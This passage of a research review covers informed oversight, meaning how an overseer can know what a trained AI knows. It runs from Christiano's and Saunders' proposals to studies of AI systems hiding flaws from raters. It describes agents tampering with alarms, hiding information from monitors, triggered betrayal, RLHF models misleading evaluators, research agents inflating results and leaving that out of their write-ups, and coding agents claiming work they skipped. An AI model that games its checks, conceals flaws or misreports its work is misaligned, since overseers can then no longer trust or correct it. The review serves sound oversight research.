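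The scheme also gives A a reason to make flaws harder to detect. A still does best to avoid work it knows B forbids, but when it isn't sure, it can lower its expected penalty by choosing work in which B is less likely to find a flaw. That would make the overseer's job harder over time.

Saunders proposes dividing the penalty for an offence by the chance of detecting it. In the example, the penalty becomes 100 for the Shakespeare essay and 1,000 for the other. The expected loss from each essay then equals the probability that it breaks the rule, which is 0.05 for the Shakespeare essay and 0.01 for the other. A writes about Shakespeare, for an expected reward of 0.85, and no longer gains by making an offence harder to detect.

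Saunders acknowledged that B will seldom know these probabilities exactly. If B deliberately underestimates them, the penalty will be too large rather than too small, so it will still deter A, but this removes only part of the excessive fear. A commenter pointed out that if A expected B to mistake an original book for an obscure piece of plagiarism, A might do best to plagiarise as obviously as possible, since obvious offences carry the smallest penalties. Saunders replied that A would still prefer to do nothing, and that blatant plagiarism would be a far better problem to have than a failure nobody notices.

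He suggested two more fixes. The first was for B to punish A only if it found both a matching book and a place in A's memory showing that A had copied it, so A would not be punished for accidental resemblances. The commenter replied that if B could tell which books A had consulted, it could just read those. The second was for the developers to choose some outputs that obviously break no rule, and for B to punish only work with more evidence against it than those outputs have on average. This would keep A from becoming too cautious to act, provided the developers chose the examples well.

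### The censored representation experiment

Most of this argument concerned hypothetical agents. In *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight*, Saunders described a small experiment that could have tested some of it on real neural networks.

The agent's task is to alter data so that the result stays close to the original but no longer reveals one sensitive fact. For example, it might rewrite medical records so that nobody can infer the patient's sex. The overseer sees each batch of altered records, along with the patient's sex for half of them, and tries to predict the sex of the remaining patients. The worse the overseer predicts, the more reward the agent gets.

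Saunders also gives the agent a reason to cheat by rewarding it when a second network, which the agent trains, recovers the sensitive fact from the altered records. The agent does best by hiding the fact in a form that its own network can read but the overseer can't. Saunders expected the agent to find such a form, though he thought this might depend on the weight of each part of the reward.

The agent's decoding network also serves as an explanation of what the agent did, because an overseer who runs it immediately learns how much information the records still contain. Saunders lets the agent choose how honest to be. The agent gives the overseer a copy of the network with random noise added to its settings, and the amount can range from none, which is full disclosure, to so much that the copy is useless.

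In the plagiarism case, nobody can be sure how many flaws the overseer missed. In this experiment, the researchers would know the sensitive fact for every record, so they could measure exactly how much the agent had hidden and how much its explanation revealed. The experiment couldn't show that ordinary training leads an agent to hide things, because it explicitly rewards the agent for hiding them. But it could compare ways of rewarding the explanation and show whether any of them led the agent to reduce the noise.

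Nobody appears to have run the experiment in *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight*. Saunders posted it as a plan on 24 May 2017 and asked for feedback, and none of the later posts on his forum profile (William_S) is about its results. The only commenter welcomed it as a more feasible kind of steganography for neural networks to discover, but doubted that a copy of the decoding network would help an overseer much without further advances in transparency.

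By the middle of 2017, Saunders had joined FHI, the Oxford institute where Christiano had been a research associate (FHI, 2017). Saunders's next post on the forum, in April 2018, was about amplification, Christiano's method for building a better-informed overseer.

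## What would it take for the overseer to know everything the agent knows?

The overseer would have to understand everything training has taught the agent, including patterns no person has noticed. Christiano calls such an overseer universal. He has a good argument that a universal overseer would solve the informed oversight problem, but nobody seems to have shown that a realistic overseer can be universal.

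### Amplification, step by step

Christiano's plan for training powerful AI, iterated amplification, needs a well-informed overseer in every round. Like ALBA, it builds each overseer from a person and copies of the previous model. Suppose that model can answer simple questions about transport, and someone asks the person whether a town should build a tram line. She splits this into smaller questions about costs, passengers and alternatives, gives each one to a copy of the model, and combines the answers. The developers then train a new model with the person and these copies as its overseer. In the next round, copies of the new model help her with harder questions.

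The new model can learn either by imitating the overseer's answers or by reinforcement, where the overseer scores the model's own answers. The informed oversight problem arises most directly with reinforcement. A commenter asked Christiano why he didn't just use imitation, since the overseer can already produce answers of the quality he wants. Christiano again answered that an aligned system has to keep up with its competitors, though he agreed that nobody would need to worry about reinforcement learning if it turned out to add nothing.

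Consulting many copies gives the overseer, B, more time to think, but B may still not know everything the new model, A, knows. During training, A can pick up regularities in the data that nobody has put into words. B can study the same data, but its step-by-step reasoning may not find everything A has learnt.

In the plagiarism example, B could read a thousand of the library's million books. A thousand copies of B, each reading a thousand books, would cover the library and find the source, but together they would have to read a million books to check one essay. In the oracle model, a thousand copies would only shorten the search for the secret string from about 38 million years to about 38,000 years.

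Christiano can accept an overseer that costs more to run than the agent, as long as it scores few enough outputs. If the overseer costs ten times as much, it should score fewer than one in ten of the agent's outputs.

B can sometimes get A's knowledge easily. If A makes pictures and looks up existing artworks in a separate memory, B can check which ones it looked at. But if A memorised the artworks during training, they are spread across its parameters, and B has no list to check.

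### The network defender

Christiano's later post, also called "Informed oversight", gives an example with higher stakes than writing an original essay. An agent defends a computer network, and B gives it a high reward when there seems to have been no attack. The agent therefore looks for actions that will lead B to conclude that nobody attacked. It could keep attackers out or disable whatever would have alerted B to them.

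Suppose real defence stops 90% of attacks, while tampering with the alarms hides 99% of them. If B gives a reward of 1 when it sees no attack and 0 otherwise, honest defence earns an average of 0.9 per attack and tampering earns 0.99.

B couldn't look at everything in the library, but on the network it might see every bit that passes through and still miss the attack because it doesn't understand what the bits do. Christiano notes that the same could happen with other goals. For example, an agent that is supposed to acquire resources for its owner could convince her that she has resources that don't exist.

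### Why not reject whatever the overseer can't understand?

The simplest remedy would be for the overseer to give a low score to any action whose purpose it can't follow, as a commenter suggested to Christiano. This rule would limit the agent to the overseer's level, but later rounds of amplification would raise that level.

Christiano answered that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that intelligent human behaviour may depend heavily on such actions. If B rejects them, A can't use them until amplification has produced an overseer that understands them. By then, more capable agents will have found subtler actions that the new overseer can't understand. A developer who rejects actions the overseer doesn't understand would always lag behind developers who accept whatever works.

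B could accept an action because similar actions had worked before, and Christiano thinks this kind of reasoning is too important to leave out. But it brings the danger back, because on the network "it worked before" may mean only that the alarm stayed silent.

He also doubted that B could sort actions into ones it understands and ones it doesn't. Any real action has many consequences that B understands and many that it doesn't. A new firewall rule might block an attacker, slow email and, for a reason B has never considered, stop a server from recording who logs in. If B rejected every action with a consequence it couldn't foresee, it would reject nearly everything.

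The commenter then proposed that B ask how much it would approve of an action if it had come up with the idea itself. B would sometimes miss a bad side effect, just as anyone making their own decisions does. Christiano replied that people who make sophisticated decisions understand why those decisions work. He allowed two exceptions, luck and very powerful search, and thought powerful search was dangerous for the same reason that training is. The commenter wasn't fully satisfied, because people also repeat things that have worked. Someone could try several ways of protecting a network, happen on one that misleads the attack detector, and keep using it.

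That can happen, but its likelihood depends heavily on the amount of search. Suppose one in a million possible settings stops the detector from raising an alarm without improving security. A person who tries 20 settings has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of finding one. A training process that tries ten million will find about ten, and the rewards will reinforce them.

Another question was whether informed oversight is just transparency research under a new name. Christiano replied that people use "transparency" for many techniques with different goals, and that his plan has two goals. The first is for B to know what A knows, so that B can judge A's behaviour, and the second is to find out when A would behave differently. Informed oversight is about the first, and the solution might not resemble current transparency research.

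The overseer also doesn't need to fully understand the agent. It only has to know the facts that the agent knows, and some systems that are hard to design contain very few such facts. Christiano gives the example of linear regression, the standard method for fitting a straight line to data. Fitting the line is much easier than working out a good one by hand, but he thinks the fitted line probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks.

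### What does universality mean?

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define what it means for one system to know everything another one knows. He first needs a way to decide what each system believes. This is easy for one of them, B, because he can ask it questions and treat its answers as its beliefs.

Asking A what it knows isn't enough, because A might lie or might not use language at all. Christiano therefore counts as A's knowledge any belief that a reasonable method would attribute to it. For example, if a chess program gives up a pawn, one can assume that it is trying to win and infer that it expects the sacrifice to pay off. Similarly, if a program prints 1 for a certain number but would have printed 0 if that number had not been prime, then it knows, in some sense, that the number is prime.

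A method is reasonable if it doesn't do the hard work itself. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, gives the example of a program that answers "Yes" to every question. It is right when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but it would be unreasonable to say that it knows the theorem. Christiano admits that he has no precise rule for what counts as reasonable and calls this the least formal part of his definition.

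He then has to define when one set of beliefs, B, is better informed than another, A. No overseer could meet a standard that required B to be more accurate than A on every question, because even true information sometimes misleads. When a healthy patient tests positive for a disease, the doctor learns the true test result but becomes less accurate about whether the patient has the disease.

Christiano instead asks whom an observer would trust. The observer could be the developer who has to decide whether to rely on B. B's beliefs dominate A's, from her standpoint, if

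E[ X | Φ(E_B, E_A) ] = E[ E_B[X] | Φ(E_B, E_A) ]

for every quantity X with a limited range and every suitable piece of information Φ about what B and A believe. Here E is the observer's expectation, E_B is B's and E_A is A's. In words, whatever the observer learns about the two sets of beliefs, her best guess about X is the same as her best guess about B's estimate of X.

The copied essay fails this test. B thinks the essay is worth 0.9, and A, which copied it, knows it is worth 0. An observer who learnt both estimates, and knew that A had written the essay, would guess something close to 0. The formula requires her to guess 0.9, so B's beliefs don't dominate A's.

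The definition also requires the observer to trust B over herself. If Φ is the information that B's estimate is about 0.2, the right-hand side of the formula is about 0.2, so her own estimate must be too. Whether an overseer is universal therefore depends on who is judging it. Christiano couldn't regard an overseer that relies on Alice's judgement as universal unless he believed that Alice knew everything he knew. Engineers at a company might reasonably trust an overseer that the company's users have reason to doubt.

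Christiano isn't sure the formula captures exactly the right property. It becomes awkward when X depends on B's own beliefs. For example, if X is 1 when B's estimate of X is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise, any estimate B gives will be wrong. He limits Φ to simple information that doesn't depend on infinitely precise values, which he considers the weakest restriction that could avoid such paradoxes.

No fixed overseer can dominate every agent, because a more sophisticated agent is always possible. Christiano therefore lets the overseer's resources grow with the agent's. A family of overseers is universal if the overseer matched to each agent dominates that agent. He hopes the overseer would need to be only slightly more powerful than the agent, since few developers could afford one that cost a million times as much.

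The standard is still demanding, because B can have good reason to trust a method of A's that it doesn't understand. Suppose A searched through many simple programs and found one that labelled a large set of pictures correctly. That success is a good reason to expect the program to label the next picture correctly too, so B has to know whatever the program implies about that picture, even if nobody can explain how the program works.

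### Why would a universal overseer solve the problem?

The Alignment Newsletter sets out Christiano's argument for how universality would fix the reward. B rewards each action with B's estimate of the action's value, E_B[U(a)]. If A always chooses the action with the higher reward, it will choose a₁ over a₂ only when B thinks a₁ is more valuable.

We can now use the definition. Let X be U(a₁) − U(a₂), the difference in true value, and let Φ be the information that B rates a₁ above a₂. Then

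E[ U(a₁) − U(a₂) | Φ ] = E[ E_B[U(a₁)] − E_B[U(a₂)] | Φ ] > 0.

So the observer also expects a₁ to be the better action. This still holds if Φ includes A's opinion because, under the definition, she still trusts B after learning what A believes. On the network, A knows that a certain action would disable the alarm. A universal B would also know this and give the action a low score.

Shah called this the use of universality he believed most and saw it as the main reason to care about the idea. The argument from universality improves on the earlier one from iterated expectations because universality covers the results of computation as well as observations, so it applies to reasoners who are far from ideal.

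But the argument assumes that B has the knowledge it lacks in all the hard examples. It also shows only what the observer should expect, and she could be wrong. Christiano thinks this is good enough, because people worry about AI safety when they have particular reasons to expect disaster, and removing those reasons would address the worry. Shah objects that the definition doesn't rule out a case where B's arguments are convincing but invalid, and the observer may then trust B completely.

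### Could a real overseer be universal?

Christiano splits this question in two. The first part is whether an overseer would be universal if it could search perfectly for the most useful information or the best argument. Here he considers debate, in which AIs argue before a human judge, and HCH, an imaginary tree of people in which each person can pass questions to others who have the same kind of help. The second part is whether real training methods can come close enough to that search.

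He has informal reasons for optimism about the first question. Suppose A predicts who is lying, using a rule it found by searching through past cases, such as that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he lies. B can check the rule against the same cases. Suppose B initially gives the rule a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, and expects it to predict correctly 80% of the time if it is true and 50% if it is false. After 48 correct predictions out of 60, B should be about 99% sure of the rule. B can then apply it to new cases and reach the same conclusions as A.

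This is much harder when A's knowledge isn't in a form that B can use. Christiano imagines an agent that predicts what will happen in a room by simulating every atom in it. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation contains a lot of information about them, but only as the positions of atoms. B would have to work out which arrangements of atoms correspond to which facts about people. Christiano suggests that B search for correspondences that explain what it already knows about Alice and Bob. Shah wasn't sure that an overseer could translate such knowledge into plain English.

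Even with perfect search, Christiano doesn't expect debate or HCH to be universal if there are no limits on the messages people can receive, because a sufficiently strange or complicated message could make a person behave badly. He would restrict people to messages that they can handle sensibly. The allowed messages would still have to be varied enough to express everything that A might know, and he hasn't shown that such a set of messages exists.

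Christiano suggests that developers of real systems could give B hints about what A is thinking by training the two together, letting B consult individual training examples, or giving B tools for interpreting A's internals. He thinks none of these would plausibly make an overseer universal without some further mechanism. Few researchers have taken up the definition since, and nobody appears to have proved or demonstrated that a realistic overseer satisfies it. Christiano's later work on eliciting latent knowledge takes a more direct approach to getting a model to report what it knows.

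### Checking the model's goals

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, uses informed oversight to check the model itself as well as its answers. Developers may reward exactly the right behaviour and still get a model that has different goals and behaves well only during training. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing the right training signal, and inner alignment is the problem of getting a model that really pursues what the signal rewards. Christiano's essay writer is an outer alignment failure, because B rewards the wrong essays. Hubinger treats informed oversight as a way to achieve inner alignment.

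In Hubinger's version, the model learns what to answer by imitating the amplified overseer. The overseer also inspects the model's internals, and training pushes the model to make them understandable and to show that it is doing what it should. Hubinger was more sceptical than Christiano about replacing imitation with reinforcement learning. He thought inspection would help in either case, because a high score shows only that the overseer likes an answer, and inspection might show whether the model had tricked the overseer.

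The two researchers agree that imitation doesn't remove the need for informed oversight. Christiano wrote that a model trained by imitation would still need informed oversight if it did sophisticated reasoning of its own. Nine of the eleven proposals for safe advanced AI that Hubinger later surveyed include an overseer that looks inside the model.

Universality alone doesn't ensure that the overseer can foresee a betrayal. The Alignment Newsletter describes a model that behaves well until it sees that someone has factored RSA-2048, a product of two very large primes, and then turns against its users. A universal overseer knows what the model knows now. But the model may never have considered what it would do if it saw the factors, so it is doubtful that the model "knows" it will betray anyone.

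Christiano proposes to remedy this by training an adversary to search for situations in which the model would misbehave. The adversary can describe a situation without producing it. For example, it doesn't need to factor RSA-2048 to test how the model would act if someone had. Developers would have to limit what the adversary may describe, because no model can behave acceptably in a situation defined as one where it has already killed everyone. Shah became more optimistic about this approach after reading Christiano's later account, but still thought a guarantee would be hard to get because the adversary has to find every serious weakness.

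### What if training finds the overseer's weak spot?

If A plans to deceive B, an overseer that knows what A is thinking can discover the plan. But a commenter pointed out that there may be no plan, because training also strengthens any unrelated line of thought that happens to trigger an error in B's scoring. On the network, for example, A might learn to write its records in a format that B's alarm misreads, with nothing in A's thinking that represents this as the reason it gets rewarded.

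Hubinger proposed that B examine how the model developed as well as the finished model. Developers can save copies of the model throughout training. If B finds a problem in the last copy, it can look for the latest copy it could still oversee properly, and the developers can retrain from there. With 1,000 saved copies, B needs about ten inspections if it halves the range each time. Halving works only if oversight, once it has failed for one copy, also fails for all later copies.

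He also expected training to change the model gradually, so that an amplified version of some earlier copy could notice an attack as it developed. If B was merely unsure about a model, the developers could retrain the model to be easier to understand. The commenter pointed out that training may use far more computing power than the model does, and so might eventually find every weakness in B. The commenter added that future training methods might jump straight to where a series of small changes would lead. Hubinger said he would be fairly surprised by such jumps, but conceded that it was still very unclear what B should look for when inspecting a model.

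Christiano's definition can cover this case if the observer applies it to the whole training process. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he accepts that someone who selects from enough computations may find one that tricks B, even if she wouldn't expect any particular one to succeed. He therefore proposes that B should dominate the entire process, including the selection.

Hubinger gives a further reason for this in *Nuances with ascription universality*, summarised in the Alignment Newsletter. A model might search for ways to betray its users, and training might then compress the results into something like a fixed table of responses. People wouldn't normally say a table has beliefs, so B could know everything the finished model "believes" and still miss the betrayal. Shah agreed that B has to be universal with respect to all of training. In the network example, B has to know why training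 favoured the record format that its alarm misreads, even if the finished agent doesn't.

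## Do today's AI systems hide flaws from the people who rate them?

Sometimes they do. AI systems often produce work with flaws that raters miss, and in one careful experiment, training on stand-ins for human ratings made raters miss more of them. In a few recent cases, a system's own record shows that the system recognised a problem with its work but left it out of its report.

These findings support three different claims, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for the others. In the plagiarism example, the first claim is that a reader may give a copied essay a high score. The second is that training on such scores may make the AI copy more often or disguise its copying better. The third is that the AI may know it copied. An AI could also fool its readers without knowing it, for example by repeating a false statement from its training data. The third claim is the hardest to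 test, and it matters most here because informed oversight is only meant to catch flaws the AI has the means to know about.

### The robot hand

An early example comes from Christiano's work at OpenAI with researchers at DeepMind. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how they trained simulated robots without writing a reward by hand. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the clip in each pair that came closer to the goal. The system fitted a reward to these choices and trained the robot on it. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time.

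Another robot was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators knew far more about the world than the robot did, but they couldn't judge depth from the video. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene.

The system started out acting at random, so the flaw came from training on the choices of evaluators who missed it. But nothing suggests that the robot's controller could distinguish grasping an object from appearing to grasp it. It only had to repeat movements that had scored well. The flaw was also easy to fix once somebody noticed it.

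### Does training on ratings make raters worse?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measures how ordinary RLHF changes how accurately people judge a model's output. It uses two tasks with known answers. In one, the model picks one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argues for its choice. In the other, the model writes a program, which counts as correct if it passes a full set of tests (34 on average).

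Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups saw work from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgements.

These people didn't supply the training reward. For the passages, Wen and colleagues trained one model on a reward fitted to earlier human judgements of similar arguments, and another on a reward fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For the programs, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

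| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After RLHF, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first row of the table, the evaluators' judgements ended up less accurate than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, because on the programs they spent slightly longer on each judgement than before and wrote slightly more tests.

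Before RLHF, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After RLHF, they could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely even more on their tests. When arguing about the passages, the original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model argued consistently for the wrong answer and invented more convincing evidence.

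Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the inaccurate reward caused the damage, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

The passage results partly reflect a shortage of time. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take most people about a quarter of an hour to read, but the evaluators had three minutes. People with no time limit had established the correct answers, so a rater with more time could have found many of the errors. This makes the problem closer to the expensive feedback that Amodei and colleagues worried about than to informed oversight. The models were also small and are now several generations old, so the effect may not be the same size in current systems.

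The experiment doesn't show that the models knew their answers were wrong. Wen and colleagues looked for such knowledge with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code after a trigger, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF models. Those models may have had no internal sign of the flaw, or the probe may have tested for the wrong one.

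In OpenAI's confession experiment, a model learnt to fool an AI judge that couldn't count, then admitted it. This comes closer to showing both that training caused the deception and that the model knew about it. But OpenAI deliberately chose a weak judge, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens with an ordinary one.

### Research agents that oversell their results

More direct evidence that a model knew about a flaw comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch's test of whether an AI can make a machine learning discovery by itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips, without internet access, to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. Epoch then compared the results with a recent human invention that neither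 model had seen, in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes.

Sol and Fable 5 both reported better results than they achieved. Sol got 15% of the human method's gain once Epoch adjusted for its slower training, and Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

They did this by repeating almost identical training runs. Scores vary randomly from run to run, so the best of many runs looks good even if the method is useless. If a useless method scores 50 on average, with a typical variation of 2 points, the best of 20 runs will score about 54.

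Both models acknowledged in their transcripts that the repeats would falsely inflate their scores, and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model). In its write-up, it mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some of the measurements. Sol didn't mention them at all. Someone who read only the write-ups would not have learned that the repeats made the results less reliable.

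Both models also barely acknowledged earlier work, even where their reasoning showed that they had built on it. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which had probably been in its training data. It did not name the method or say that it had drawn on existing work, although it had searched the code it was given for the method's initials. This is very close to Christiano's plagiarising writer, because the task asked for something new and the search shows that the model knew the source.

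Owen and Bye are not sure how far the inflated results reflect intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Epoch tested only a few models on one task and didn't compare them before and after training on ratings, so its results can't show what caused the behaviour. Epoch caught the problems because its researchers checked every result and could read the transcripts. That may not work with a model that keeps signs of such problems out of its written reasoning.

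Coding agents leave out similar facts when they report on much simpler work. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or documents, then compared each agent's final report with the record of what it had done. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent hadn't opened some of the files. In about four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. So in slightly more than half of all runs, the agent skipped files and didn't disclose it.

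The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that overstated their work missed these defects almost twice as often as agents that went through every file. Letting an agent delegate parts of the work to helper agents increased the number of files covered but didn't make the reports honest.

An overseer with the record can expose this flaw in seconds by comparing two lists of files, but one with only the report may have to redo the review. The agent had opened the files itself, so it had access to the facts, but it may have lost track of them during a long task. This is therefore weaker evidence than Epoch's transcripts that an AI knew about the flaw in its output, although it covers many more runs.

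A study of complete research papers also suggests that reading the finished document is a poor way to find flaws. According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*, the researchers and several US national laboratories assessed 135 AI-written papers and found integrity defects in 114. Only three of the nine agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review. Such a defect could result from carelessness, so we can't tell from the count how often an agent knew about the flaw.

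Some overseers have a much easier job because they have already worked through the problem themselves. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a trial in which agents spent six days on the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers then judged the agents' work. The agents had done all the engineering but made little progress on the questions, and the researchers rejected both attempts outright. These judges came close to being the informed overseer that Christiano wanted, but a developer can only repeat this where somebody has already done the research.

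### How original are AI research proposals?

Christiano's 2016 example of a plagiarising essay writer was a thought experiment. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tested a real version with 13 experts and 50 research documents written by language models. They generated 36 of the documents as new proposals in the experts' fields. The other 14 were examples that earlier researchers had published to show what their systems could do.

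Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to presume plagiarism and look for the source. When an expert reported a close match, they emailed the source's authors to check. The authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. Seven of the 12 followed the method of one or two earlier papers step by step, and the other five combined large parts of two or three papers without credit. The share rises to 36% if we add the cases where Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the authors. The confirmed cases included five of the 14 published examples.

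One of these was a proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification". It reproduced a published method for measuring how uncertain a language model is, but changed the terms, for example by calling a weighted adjacency matrix a "resonance graph". Expert reviewers in an earlier study, who had been asked to rate novelty, missed the source. Overall, they rated the AI proposals as more novel than proposals written by people.

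This strongly supports the claim that raters miss flaws, and it shows how much detection depends on whether a rater is suspicious. The 24% figure is less certain, because a sample of 50 is small and experts who are told to expect plagiarism may see too much of it. In four cases the source's authors lowered an expert's score by at least two points on the five-point scale. But the experts had limited time and may have missed some sources. They also didn't examine human proposals in the same way, so we can't tell whether people would have copied less.

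The study doesn't establish that the models knew they were copying. A model can learn a method during training and reproduce it later with no record of where it came from. But the system that wrote the new proposals looked up related papers before drafting, and in some cases those papers may have included the source. Gupta and Pruthi also didn't compare models before and after training on ratings.

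Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers, then tested whether software could find the sources. Given each copy together with its source, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both recognised about 89% of the copies. When they had to search a database of papers for the source, GPT-4o caught 69% and Claude 51%. From memory alone, GPT-4o caught 33% and Claude 1%. Gupta and Pruthi also tried 36 of the copies on Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers, and neither caught any.

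These results fit the library example well, since comparing two texts is fairly easy and most of the difficulty is in finding the right one. But a search by topic does far better than the random search in that example. Real cases are probably harder than this test, because GPT-4o copied each proposal from a single paper. All seven step-by-step copies that the experts found had already passed a search-based check.

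AI checkers have improved a great deal since then. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested them on papers that evaluate public policies. In tests with one error at a time, the share of errors the best checker caught rose from around 30% to 99% in about eighteen months. These tests don't show whether checkers have become as good at finding sources, because a paper can borrow its whole method and contain no errors.

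### The dispute over an enzyme discovery

Even experts with access to an AI's results may be unable to settle whether those results are original. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the discovery, in the genetic code of viruses, of a system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for gene editing. Nobody yet knows what the new system does. Anthropic said that Claude had found it "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that about 950 agents searched more than 200,000 sequences in 21 hours.

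Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen whose team had studied the same structures since 2022, questioned this account. He said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched that work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog, yapay zekayı eğittiğinden* (2026) reports that his team had often used Claude and had given it important findings. He therefore suspects that the discovery drew on his own research.

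The match between the two findings is weak evidence of copying, because two teams that search the same kind of DNA data can find the same enzyme independently. An unusual structure shared by two essays would be stronger evidence, since one writer probably took it from the other. To rule out copying, an outsider would need to see what Claude was trained on, what instructions it received and how the agents reached the result. A judge who had only the finding would have none of this information and so could not score the finding's originality.

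### When a machine can check the work

The problem is much smaller when a computer can check everything that matters about an output. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released one such output, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge published a four-page note but no paper setting out the argument. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A person reading one line a second without a break would need more than six months to read it, but volunteers certified it as correct within a day.

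*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) lists the checks that volunteers ran. The formal statement had to match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and the code had to compile. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. Several other programs then checked the proof itself, two of which have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. The volunteers ran these checks on an inert copy so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports Rubinstein's own checks of all 175,187 files, which found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

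An overseer can confirm that a formal proof is correct, like a completed Sudoku, without knowing how the agent produced it. A false step would have failed the check, regardless of what Claude knew or whether anyone could follow its reasoning. The tests in the programming experiment gave much weaker protection, because a program can pass every test an evaluator writes and still fail on other inputs.

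The computer can't check whether the statement is the right one. An AI that wrote its own statement could prove something much easier and give it a famous name. That wasn't a danger here because people had already written the statement and experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) report adding the statement to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, more than a year before the proof appeared, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. For a new theory, an AI may write the definitions as well as the proofs, and somebody then has to check that the definitions mean what the AI says they do.

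A successful check also doesn't help people understand the proof. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. His draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. The Lean proof has no such gaps, but a mathematician who wants to understand it has to rely on prose that AI helped write, and no proof checker can verify that this prose describes the proof accurately.

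The check also doesn't cover whether a proof credits the people whose ideas it uses. Rubinstein's draft includes a survey of the published results that the proof uses, but he had to compile it separately. A proof that relied on somebody's unpublished idea without naming them would still pass every check.

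## Can a second AI find the flaws for the overseer?

When no automatic check exists, a second AI can do much of the searching for flaws. In experiments, AI critics have helped human judges and weaker AI judges catch flaws they would otherwise have missed. This happened mainly when the critic was better than the judge at spotting flaws and the judge checked the critic's claims. A critic can still fail when the evidence of a flaw exists only in the first AI's computation.

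The question left open in 2016 was how to get the arguments against an output, since the agent, A, loses reward by giving them. A second AI rewarded for finding flaws doesn't have this conflict of interest.

### Paying for flaws

Suppose again that a copied essay scores 0.9 while the overseer, B, thinks it is original, but 0.2 once B has seen the source. An original essay by A scores 0.8. A critic gets a reward of 1 whenever it shows B a real flaw, and it loses nothing when the essay's score falls.

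The critic doesn't have to catch every copy. If it catches a copied essay with probability p, copying earns A an average of 0.9 − 0.7p, which is less than 0.8 once p is above 1/7. A critic that catches one copy in five is therefore good enough, as long as A can't predict which copies it will catch. If A can predict this, training will move A towards the copies the critic misses.

Rewarding the critic for finding flaws also encourages false accusations. Suppose 10 essays in 100 are copies, and the critic accuses 8 of those 10 along with 18 of the 90 honest ones. Only 8 of its 26 accusations are right. This does little harm if B can check each accusation by reading two texts side by side. Otherwise, B must either ignore the critic or punish a lot of honest work.

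The objection to Christiano's separate explainer, C, also applies to the critic, which has to find information A already has. Using a copy of A as the critic partly solves this problem. The copy has learned everything A learned in training, including how agents like A tend to cheat, but it has no record of what A did on this particular essay. In the oracle model, a fresh copy of A may have learned that the back door exists, but it would still have to search 2^80 strings to find the one A used.

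### Critiques of summaries

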